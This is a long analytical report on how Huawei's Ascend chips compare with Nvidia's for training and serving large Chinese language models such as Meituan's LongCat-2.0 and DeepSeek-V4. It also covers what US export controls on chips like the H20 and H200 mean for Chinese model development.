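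If "50,000 chips" means 50,000 complete 910Cs, each with twice the peak speed of a 910B, the cluster would have delivered only about 9% of its peak, a poor result. If Meituan was counting dies, the calculation above does not change.

On either reading, many of the chips' dies came from TSMC, and most of their memory came from Huawei's stockpile of foreign-made memory. LongCat-2.0 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese developer can pre-train a very large model on Huawei's designs and software, but weak evidence that SMIC and CXMT can supply the parts for the next one. Even with foreign parts, the supply of chips was limited. If they were 910Bs, Meituan used a sixth of the roughly 300,000 that Huawei had made with its memory stockpile by the end of 2025.

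### What the substitution cost

DeepSeek's V3 run can serve as a comparison because its chip-hours are public. DeepSeek used 35% of the peak speed of its H800s, while Meituan used about 19% of its chips' peak. An H800's peak speed is 2.6 times that of a 910B, so each H800 did nearly five times as much work per hour as each of Meituan's chips (2.6 from chip speed times 1.9 from utilization). At DeepSeek's rate, about 10,000 H800s would have matched Meituan's 50,000 chips.

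The penalty is smaller in dollars. At 2022 prices, 50,000 910Bs cost about $800 million, and 10,000 H100s (close relatives of the H800) cost about $450 million. The extra electricity for 33 days costs only about $1 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large company can afford an extra $350 million for chips it will use for years. The comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's advantage, because DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were far easier to keep busy than 50,000 are.

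Adapting to Chinese chips also took engineering time. Meituan's team began in 2023 with clusters of about a thousand chips, according to 赵. It wrote its own operators for several parts of the model, including attention and the mixture of experts, and rewrote a number of basic ones that weren't precise enough. Developers working with Nvidia's chips can usually use ready-made operators, according to 数智前线.

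Some of that work guarded against silent errors. If the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, engineers can't tell a faulty chip from ordinary noise, so Meituan made its operators deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same output. It also checked memory for accidental bit flips. According to Meituan, the run finished without rolling back to an earlier saved state and without a jump in the error rate that it couldn't recover from. Meituan also says it cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilisation 1.5-fold. It published no baseline for either figure, so they can't be compared with results on Nvidia's chips.

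This software can be reused for the next run. LongCat-2.5, a model of the same size released in November 2026, works better on chips with less than 80 gigabytes of memory. In fine-tuning on long texts, each chip processed 86% more than with a simple baseline method, according to *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* (杨, 2026).

### How the design suits weak chips

Meituan had to work around small, slow memory as well as slow arithmetic. At 16 bits per parameter, LongCat-2.0 takes up 3.2 terabytes, which fills the memory of 50 chips with 64 gigabytes each before the run stores any intermediate results. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that memory was the main bottleneck.

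LongCat-2.0 reduces computation by routing most tokens through few of its parameters. Some of its experts do no computation, so a token sent to one of them skips that step. Easy tokens therefore use as few as 33 billion parameters, and hard ones use up to 56 billion.

Another 135 billion parameters sit in a lookup table. An ordinary language model has a small table with one list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. LongCat-2.0 adds a much larger one, with entries for short sequences of tokens that recur in text. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the model can store what it has learned about common phrases without recomputing it. But at 16 bits per parameter, the table alone fills more than four 64-gigabyte chips, so Meituan had to invent an additional way of splitting it across the cluster. Meituan also kept the table below a tenth of all parameters, and its experiments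 showed no benefit once the share passed a half, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a third-party summary of Meituan's engineering notes.

Sparse attention deals with long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek had already developed a method in which a small helper network, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens and the model attends only to the best ones. Meituan's version, LongCat Sparse Attention, fixes two weaknesses in it:

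- The indexer still has to score every earlier token. Meituan lets it score whole blocks of text roughly first and then individual tokens only in the promising blocks. Neighbouring layers of the model tend to pick the same tokens, so one round of scoring also serves two layers.
- The chosen tokens are scattered around the memory, and fetching scattered data is slow. Meituan reserves part of the selection for tokens that lie next to each other, so that the chip can read them in one sweep.

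Fetching data efficiently matters more on a 910B than on an Nvidia H100, which has twice the memory bandwidth. But sparse attention probably did little for most of the 33 days of training. LongCat-2.0 was trained on million-token texts for only hundreds of billions of its 35 trillion training tokens. In two smaller Meituan models, the engineers introduced sparse attention only in the last third of the long-text stage, according to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026). The main benefit of sparse attention is cheaper inference.

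The grouping of machines did help throughout. Chips within each unit of up to 48 machines have fast links, while slower network connections join the units. Meituan divided the work in six ways, including by expert, by stage of the model and by stretch of text, and kept the heaviest traffic inside a unit. This layout raised pre-training speed by about 30%, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. It follows the same logic as DeepSeek's rule of sending each token to at most four servers, but Meituan's cluster was 25 times as large.

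### How good the model is

The model card compares LongCat-2.0 with American models that were available in June 2026. The table shows a selection, in percent.

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 54.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 70.7 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
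| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMO-AnswerBench) | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 90.0 |

LongCat-2.0 leads on none of these tests, but it scores close to GPT-5.5 on the two programming tests and about ten points below Claude Opus 4.8 on software repair. Meituan measured some of the scores itself and took others from the American companies' own reports, so the test conditions differ. Independent tests place the model lower, around the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra.

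It is hard to say how much of that shortfall comes from the chips. Meituan is a delivery company with less experience in language models than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and post-training and data affect these scores a lot. The training run also used only about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on the same cluster at the same rate would take about eleven months, so the chips do limit how far Meituan could go just by training a bigger model.

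### A run the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more demanding test. It came out in July 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), appeared to be catching up with the best American models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, sending each token to 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume it was the same as LongCat's 35 trillion and estimate that training took 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly more than the 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that the rule of thumb gives. The true figure could easily be double or half their estimate.

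Moonshot appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, so the times below are for a hypothetical run on Huawei's newer 950DT. A GB300 is one B300 chip in the version Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

| Cluster | Time for a run the size of K3 |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days |

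The 49-day estimate is somewhat optimistic. It implies that the 950DTs deliver about 23% of their 16-bit peak over the whole run, while LongCat's chips delivered about 19%. At LongCat's rate, the run would take 59 days. But the 950, unlike the 910C, supports 8-bit floating-point computation, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer who got 8-bit training to work on the 950DT could finish faster.

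### Why training widens the gap

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful work as a 910C or 950DT in training, compared with three to five times in generating answers. Most of the training gap comes from arithmetic speed, since pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic and the B300 has five times the 950DT's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The rest comes from how much of its peak each cluster reaches. The five-day figure assumes 44% for Nvidia, twice Huawei's share. Shares from real runs give a similar result. If Nvidia's chips reach DeepSeek's 35% and Huawei's reach LongCat's 19%, the same run takes about six days on Nvidia's chips and 59 on Huawei's, a ratio of a little over nine.

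Chinese clusters lose more of their peak performance partly because their software is immature and partly because they need more chips for the same work. In pre-training, all the chips work on one model and must combine their results after every step, so the whole cluster waits for its slowest chip and stops if one fails. When a company serves a model to users, it runs many separate copies, and a broken chip takes down only one of them.

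Suppose each chip fails on average once in five years, and the cluster loses 15 minutes to redoing work and restarting after each failure. A cluster of 10,000 chips would run for about 4.4 hours between failures and make progress 95% of the time. A cluster of 50,000 would run for only 53 minutes between failures and make progress 78% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer can't fully make up for chips that are a fifth as fast by using five times as many. Chinese chips probably also fail more often. A person in the industry told 赵 that training on Chinese clusters isn't very stable.

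### The rest of the programme

The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model, with experiments and post-training taking most of the rest. If the final run takes 49 days on 50,000 950DTs and is a fifth of the total, the whole programme would take that cluster about eight months. The same programme would take less than a month on 50,000 GB300s.

A developer short of chips cuts experiments first, because it can still release a model without them. Meituan compared its sparse attention with DeepSeek's on a test model with 3 billion active parameters, but on one with 27 billion it compared the method only with an older kind of attention. Meituan had a cluster of 50,000 chips, but *LongCat Sparse Attention* still attributes the missing comparison partly to limited training resources. Meituan therefore has less evidence that its method beats DeepSeek's at the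 larger size.

Chips from other Chinese makers could take over some of this work. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Baidu has trained versions of its Ernie models on its own Kunlun chips and built a cluster of 34,000 of them. The makers use different software, number formats and links between chips, so engineers can't easily combine their chips for a single pre-training run. But engineers can run separate experiments or post-training jobs on each maker's chips and keep a uniform set of Ascends for the final run.

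Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a mostly Chinese programme on the scale of K3. That is about a sixth to a third of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs to serve its users. At eight to ten Huawei chips per Nvidia chip, the same programme would need 5,000 to 12,500 Nvidia chips, which Nvidia produces in less than a day.

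## The cost per token on Chinese chips: DeepSeek-V4

Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's at running a finished model than at training one, and DeepSeek's V4 models are a good case for measuring how much closer. DeepSeek adapted the models to Huawei's chips, publishes its prices, and lets anyone download the models, so outsiders can measure their speed on rival hardware. Current estimates put the hardware cost per token on Huawei's Ascend 950DT at roughly 1.5 to 2 times that on Nvidia's B300.

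### The two models and their chips

DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, lists 33 trillion pre-training tokens for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash. At six operations per token for each active parameter, pre-training Pro took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, almost the same as Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Flash took about a quarter as much as Pro.

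Within hours of the release, Huawei's engineers held a livestream on how they had adapted the 950PR and 950DT to V4, according to Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. This support covers inference. DeepSeek had also designed some of its serving code for both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Each time an expert in V4-Pro processes a token, the chip does about 132 million operations and exchanges about 21,500 bytes with other chips, or 6,144 operations per byte. As in V3's training, DeepSeek runs the computation and communication at the same time, so communication adds no time if the links keep up with the arithmetic. An Ascend 950, at 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, needs links of only about 160 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast and needs about 800. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and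 Ascend chips and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster, though it published only the Nvidia version of the code.

It is less clear which chips trained V4. The technical report doesn't name them, and press reports conflict. Gordon (2026) writes in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends for training, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that Huawei's statement didn't specify the stage at which the chips were used.

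Two details make it more likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's description of its training code refers to parts that only Nvidia's chips have, such as the processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Huawei also began mass production of its newest Ascend chip, the 950PR, only in early 2026, too late for most of the pre-training of a model released in April. Any Ascends in that run would have been older 910s, which don't support the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek trains in. So although V4 is good evidence about inference on Chinese chips, it is poor evidence about pre-training on them.

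### Scarce chips and changing prices

At launch, DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the price of Pro, which was up to 12 times that of Flash. Sultan and Baptista report in *DeepSeek Makes Permanent 75% Price Cut on V4‑Pro AI Model* that DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 supernodes, its big linked systems. Chow and Chen add that DeepSeek expected Pro's throughput to be a problem until then.

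The price has since changed twice. DeepSeek permanently cut it by 75% on 22 May (Zieminski, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*). In August it released the final version of Pro and raised its prices (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The table gives the price of a million output tokens.

| From | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Pro's price relative to Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
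| 24 April | $3.48 | $0.28 | 12.4 times |
| 22 May | $0.87 | $0.28 | 3.1 times |
| 16 August, off-peak | $1.98 | $0.66 | 3 times |
| 16 August, peak hours | $3.96 | $1.32 | 3 times |

Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as Flash, so hardware cost can't easily explain a twelvefold difference in price. DeepSeek was probably using the price to hold down demand for a model it could serve only in small quantities. From May onwards, the ratio of the two prices was close to the ratio of parameters used per token.

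The price changes did not follow Huawei's deliveries as DeepSeek had predicted. The cut came before the second half of the year, and the increase came in the middle of it, when the new supernodes should have been arriving. DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the peak price as 27 yuan per million output tokens, which is higher than the launch price of 24. Peak hours are working hours in Beijing, so the new prices encourage users to move flexible work to nights and weekends. DeepSeek also rations use by limiting simultaneous requests to 2,500 for Flash and 500 for Pro, according to its price list, *Models & Pricing*.

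### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The speed of prefill, when the model reads the prompt, depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can load a parameter from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the chip has to reload the parameters and its stored data about the conversation to produce one token per user.

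Operators spread the cost of loading by writing answers for many users in the same step. Loading and arithmetic take equally long when the number of users is

*B* = (*W* × *p*) / (2 × *A* × *b*)

*W* is the size of the model in bytes, *p* is the chip's speed in operations per second, *A* is the number of active parameters and *b* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The 2 is there because producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as in training. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's experts in 4-bit numbers and most of the rest in 8-bit numbers, so *W* is about 0.8 terabytes. *B* comes to about 2,000 users for the 950DT and 5,000 for the B300, regardless of how many chips share the model.

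With fewer users than that, memory bandwidth limits the speed, and Nvidia's B300 has twice as much of it as Huawei's 950DT. With more users, arithmetic speed is the limit, and the B300's is about five times as high. The B300 should therefore decode two to five times as fast. The formula ignores stored conversations, which add memory traffic and so narrow Nvidia's lead slightly. Pre-training resembles prefill with extra steps, so Nvidia's lead is larger there than in decode.

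Huawei has measured the difference between the phases. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei, ran DeepSeek-R1 on that system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. They used 8-bit integers and found no meaningful loss of accuracy on 16 tests.

| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 1,943 |
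| Tokens per second for each trillion operations of peak speed | 4.45 | 1.29 |
| Share of peak arithmetic in use | about 33% | about 10% |

The last row follows from R1's 37 billion active parameters and the peak speed of about 1.5 quadrillion operations per second that the other two rows imply. During decode, nine-tenths of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused, so faster arithmetic helps little without faster memory.

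Serving each user faster also lowers throughput. The decode figure is for a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, or at least 20 tokens a second for each user. When Zuo and colleagues required less than 15 milliseconds, the system handled fewer users at a time, and each chip produced 538 tokens a second.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that their system beats published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800 in both phases. But they compare tokens per unit of peak speed instead of tokens per dollar, which is what a buyer cares about. Their measure favours a chip with slow arithmetic and plenty of bandwidth.

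### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

Liang Wenfeng told investors in the leaked meeting that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips were on a par with about 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that he also thought Huawei's latest systems could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested the ratio with a model of the hardware. They estimate that a GB300 produces 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as a 950DT, which is within the range of two to five given above. Liang's ratio is therefore cautious for inference. For pre-training, they estimate that Nvidia's lead is eight to ten times, so the ratio is far too favorable to Huawei.

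Their estimate comes from specifications, and real systems can fall far short of those. AMD's MI355X chip has about the same memory bandwidth as Nvidia's GB200, yet SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* gives it 1,571 tokens per second on V4-Pro against the GB200's 9,584 when each user gets 42 tokens a second. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that AMD's engineers made V4-Pro over 100 times faster on the MI355X within about a month. If Huawei's software were as immature as AMD's was in April, Nvidia's real lead would be far more than threefold. Huawei's software seems unlikely to be that immature, because Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly designed for Ascend chips.

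The CloudMatrix results allow a check against real measurements. At the rates in the table, a 910C takes about 1.2 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt and 0.5 seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer. That is around 5,300 tokens per second, or 4,000 after scaling for V4-Pro's larger number of active parameters. The GB200 handled 9,584 tokens per second on requests of the same size, 2.4 times as many, and gave each user answers twice as fast. Nvidia's lead would be larger if both chips answered at the same speed, so a ratio of three or four looks about right. The check is crude because the two tests were run a year apart on different models.

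### The hardware cost of a token

At the prices Epoch AI uses, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Huawei's chip costs half as much and does about a third of the work. Its hardware cost per token is then

(20,000 / 40,000) × 3 = 1.5

times Nvidia's. The result depends directly on the throughput ratio.

| Nvidia's lead in tokens per chip | Basis | Huawei's hardware cost per token |
|---|---|---|
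| 2.9 to 3.3 | Model of the hardware | 1.45 to 1.65 times Nvidia's |
| 4 | Liang's ratio | 2 times |
| 3.7 to 5.7 | Measured GB300 rack against a discounted estimate for Ascends | 1.9 to 2.8 times |
| 8 to 10 | Pre-training | 4 to 5 times |

The third row comes from dividing two published figures by the number of chips. In a test, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens of V4-Pro a day. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, who give that figure, estimate that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day. The test favoured Nvidia with shorter prompts and better-tuned software, so the top of the row's range is probably too pessimistic about Huawei.

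The 950DT is the better of Huawei's two new chips for running DeepSeek-V4, but Huawei is making more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs in 2026. The 950PR has a fifth of the B300's bandwidth and arithmetic speed, so its throughput should be about a fifth of the B300's in both prefill and decode. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown*, a weak source, gives the 950PR's price as $13,700. If that is right, the 950PR's hardware cost per token is about 1.7 times the B300's.

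Electricity hardly changes the comparison. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, even though it takes several Ascends to match one GB300. They estimate that the older 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT. Energy is also a small part of the total cost. Shan and colleagues put the total power draw of a B200, including its share of the data centre, at 2.17 kilowatts. If a GB200 draws the same, generating a million tokens at 9,584 tokens per second takes about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than one cent. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of those tokens at six cents.

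In dollars, the extra cost is small. Shan and colleagues calculate that a GB300 can serve V4-Pro for $0.156 per million output tokens, with 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and 50 tokens a second for each user. At 1.5 to 2 times that cost, a 950DT would serve it for $0.23 to $0.31. If the chips stood idle half the time, those figures would double but still be below the $0.87 that DeepSeek charged after its May price cut.

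### Other reasons for DeepSeek's low prices

V4-Pro launched at $3.48, compared with $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's, according to Gordon. Price depends on the size of the model, the seller's margin and the chips it runs on, and DeepSeek differs from the American companies on all three, so the gap alone doesn't show that Chinese computing is cheap.

DeepSeek's models need little computation per token, especially in long conversations. V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. One merges the data stored for every four earlier tokens into a single entry and reads only the most relevant entries, at most 1,024 in Pro. The other merges the data for every 128 tokens and reads all the entries, about 7,800 in a million-token conversation. Both also keep the last 128 tokens in full. At a million tokens, Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the stored data that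 its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters. DeepSeek also keeps the stored data on disk, so a customer who sends the same long document again pays $0.022 per million tokens off-peak, a thirtieth of the price of new input. These methods save money on Nvidia's chips too.

The benchmark costs above suggest that hardware is only a small part of even DeepSeek's prices. American companies don't publish their costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $25 or $30 is margin. DeepSeek has less freedom to charge a high margin because its models are free to download. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* quotes a KB Securities analyst who argued that other companies would undercut DeepSeek with its own model if it charged too much. KB Securities expected the price to no more than double in August, but DeepSeek more than doubled Pro's off-peak price and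 raised its peak price 4.6-fold, so its competitors were either less of a threat than expected or also short of chips.

DeepSeek may also be selling below cost to win customers, which it could afford because its investors have just put in 50 billion yuan. The benchmarks don't suggest that its prices depend on a subsidy, but they exclude the costs of its free chat service, research and staff.

DeepSeek's prices also cover tokens from an unknown mix of chips. In September 2025 most of its tokens still came from Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. It has since added Ascend chips but has not published how much of its traffic they handle. A low price for V4 therefore can't show what a token costs on a Huawei chip.

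### Memory and the size of the model

A common argument holds that Chinese companies can't serve very large models cheaply because their servers don't have enough memory. A model that doesn't fit in one server has to use the slower network between servers, so throughput falls sharply. If so, Chinese developers would have to stay with small models, and the controls on memory would limit the capability available to Chinese users as well as raise the price they pay.

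The argument works for ordinary servers. Eight Ascend 910Bs have 512 GB of memory, enough for V4-Flash in 8-bit form but too little for V4-Pro even with 4-bit experts. The instructions for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, use one eight-chip Ascend server for *DeepSeek V4 Flash* and four for *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Shan and colleagues found a similar problem with Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which reach the limits of the network much earlier than 72-chip racks do, because a rack keeps all the traffic between experts on its fast links.

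Huawei's larger systems mostly avoid the problem. The linked chips in a CloudMatrix have about 49 terabytes of memory in total, more than twice as much as a GB300 rack. In 8-bit form, V4-Pro takes up about 3% of the CloudMatrix's memory, and a model with 10 trillion parameters would take up about a fifth.

Memory per chip still matters once the model fits. SemiAnalysis compared racks of GB200s and GB300s on V4-Pro and found that the GB300s did up to 2.31 times as much work per dollar, despite costing 20% more per chip. It attributes the gain to the GB300's larger memory (288 GB per chip instead of 192), which allowed a more efficient way of dividing up the work. The GB300 also does 4-bit arithmetic faster, so memory may not explain the whole gain. The 950DT has only 144 GB, but this is less of a handicap than it seems because the chip has about 2.5 times as much memory as a B300 for each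 unit of arithmetic speed.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with Flash or 6.9 trillion with Pro. That 3.5-fold difference is close to the 3.8-fold difference in active parameters and well below the 5.6-fold difference in total size. On linked systems, then, the cost of a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters and much less on total size.

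The number of chips is a tighter limit. After allowing for downtime and uneven demand, the same 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the traffic went to Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with Pro. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer from DeepSeek's revenue that its customers use 3 to 10 trillion a day, not counting the free chat service. The Ascends could cover all of that with Flash, but perhaps less than half with Pro.

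## Nvidia's H20 and H200: why chips for running models also matter for building them

A token costs roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much to produce on Huawei's newest chip as on Nvidia's. The controls make Chinese models more expensive to run, and they may also make them less capable, because developers run models to build better ones. Comparing two Nvidia chips that Washington has allowed into China helps show how much this matters: the H20, which is poor at pre-training but good at inference, and the H200, which is good at both.

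### How the H20 got past the rule

The October 2023 rule based its licence requirement on arithmetic performance. A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800, or if its TPP passed 1,600 and its performance density was above 5.92. To make the H20, Nvidia took a processor of the H100's generation, cut its arithmetic speed by about 85% and kept the large die, which gave the chip a TPP of about 2,400 and a density of about 3. Neither test included memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 had.

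The table uses figures from Somala's *Ban the H20* and from two think-tank analyses discussed below. The last column repeats the earlier example of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on 50,000 chips. Nvidia proposed the B30A, a cut-down version of the B300, for China in 2025, but President Trump declined to approve it.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
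| H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | 16 months |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | 73 days |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 73 days |
| B30A (reported) | 30,000 | 4.0 | 38 days |

Somala wrote in ChinaTalk, while the H20 was still on sale, that it generates 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak and has 25% less delay per token when serving few users at once. An H100 uses only about a tenth of its arithmetic capacity while generating an answer, so the H20, with 15% of the H100's capacity, has enough.

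The H20's advantage disappears when many users share the chips. By the formula used earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the H20 keeps its lead up to about 700 users per copy of the model. Beyond that, its arithmetic speed limits it, and with thousands of users the H100 is more than six times as fast. The H100 is also far faster at reading prompts. So the H20 is better than the H100 for some inference, mostly long conversations with few users at a time, and the common claim that it beats the H100 "at inference" is too broad.

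### Ban it or sell it

Somala wanted the H20 banned before inference became the main use of AI chips. Old chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, and he thinks a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the current generation's output. Any H20s sold before a ban would therefore stay useful for years after it. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. A million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of only about 150,000 H100s, but they have the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s, about as much as all the chips Huawei is making in 2026 combined.

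His other main argument is weaker. He calculates that if China had 15 times less hardware but ran its models 30 times more efficiently, it could do twice as much inference as the United States. The factor of 30 rests on R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI's price includes an unknown margin, and American companies can adopt DeepSeek's published methods.

People who favoured sales pointed out that the H20 was a modest chip. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it Nvidia's "fourth-best". They also argued that sales keep China from building its own chip industry, an argument that applies to the H200 as well. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call.

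Washington halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Almost no sales followed. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the previous quarter and thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next one if politics allowed. It sold about $50 million worth that quarter, or 4,000 to 5,000 chips at the reported price of $10,000 to $13,000. By then Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying them.

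### How running a model improves the next one

Inference contributes to capability most directly through reinforcement learning, the core of modern post-training. The model generates attempts at a task, often thousands of tokens long, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the good ones. Generating the attempts is inference, the same work as answering a customer, and only the adjustment resembles pre-training.

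The share of chip time that goes to writing follows from numbers already given. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six. If the developer generates *n* tokens for each one it trains on, then the share is

*σ* = (2*n* / *u*<sub>g</sub>) / (2*n* / *u*<sub>g</sub> + 6 / *u*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *u*<sub>g</sub> is utilisation while generating, about 10%, and *u*<sub>t</sub> is utilisation while training, which Somala puts at 30% to 50%. Even if the developer trains on every token it generates, generation takes 50% to 63% of the chip time. If it discards three of every four attempts, that share is 82% at 35% training utilisation. Reinforcement learning therefore spends most of its chip time on inference, although most of its arithmetic may be in adjusting the model.

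A developer with both H20s and H800s can use the H20s to generate the model's attempts at problems and the H800s to adjust the model. How well this works depends on the length of the attempts. No user is waiting for an answer during training, so the developer can generate thousands of attempts at once, but the H20 handles such large batches poorly. Long chains of reasoning store so much data in memory that fewer attempts fit at once, and then the H20's memory matters more than the H100's faster arithmetic.

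Inference also produces training data. A strong reasoning model can write worked solutions, which the developer filters and uses to train another model. Somala describes a loop in which the improved model becomes the basis for a better reasoning model, which writes better data. Creating the data can take little compute, and it used only 5,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1.

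Evaluation is even cheaper. Developers learn from an experiment only if they test the resulting model, and tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) can be lengthy. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, with five tries at each and 200,000 tokens per try. Those billion tokens would cost about $160 on a GB300 at the hardware costs given earlier for V4-Pro, and $230 to $310 on a 950DT. Real agents also reread long histories, which raises the cost, but a higher cost per token won't stop anyone from testing models.

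Agents that do research could need far more inference compute. They write code, propose changes to a model, run the experiment and read the results, and a developer with more inference capacity can run more agents in parallel. Somala argues that small early advantages could compound, since better agents find better methods, which make better agents. He also notes that the experiments they propose need training compute. A company with plenty of H20s and few H100s could run many agents but few of their experiments at once, so for this use the H20 can only partly replace the chips that the controls ban.

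### How much of a developer's compute this takes

Frontier developers don't publish how they divide their chips among these uses, and the best evidence is indirect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, judges in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that most of the computing power frontier companies use to develop models is "likely" spent on internal research, not on training the models they release, but it gives no number. Epoch AI also found that most computing at AI companies goes to experiments, but many of these are small pre-training runs, which are not inference.

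The only detailed account comes from DeepSeek, and it is old. R1's additional training used about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. If a little over half of that additional training went to generating attempts, inference made up around 3% of the two reported runs combined. That figure excludes all experiments and describes the first generation of reasoning models. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so 3% is surely too low for 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

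If inference is a share *s* of a development programme and its cost rises by a factor *k*, the whole programme costs 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) times as much. A developer with a fixed budget then gets less work done by the same factor, and the earlier formula for a follower's delay converts that loss into months. The table uses Huawei's penalty of 1.5 to 2 for *k* and Amodei's guess that efficiency improves fourfold each year.

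| Share of development that is inference | Cost of the programme | Delay on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1 to 2 months |
| 50% | 1.25 to 1.5 times | 2 to 3.5 months |
| 80% | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 3 to 5 months |

If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year, the delays are 50% longer. Higher inference costs therefore limit capability, but they delay it by only a few months, and a company with more money can avoid most of that delay by spending more.

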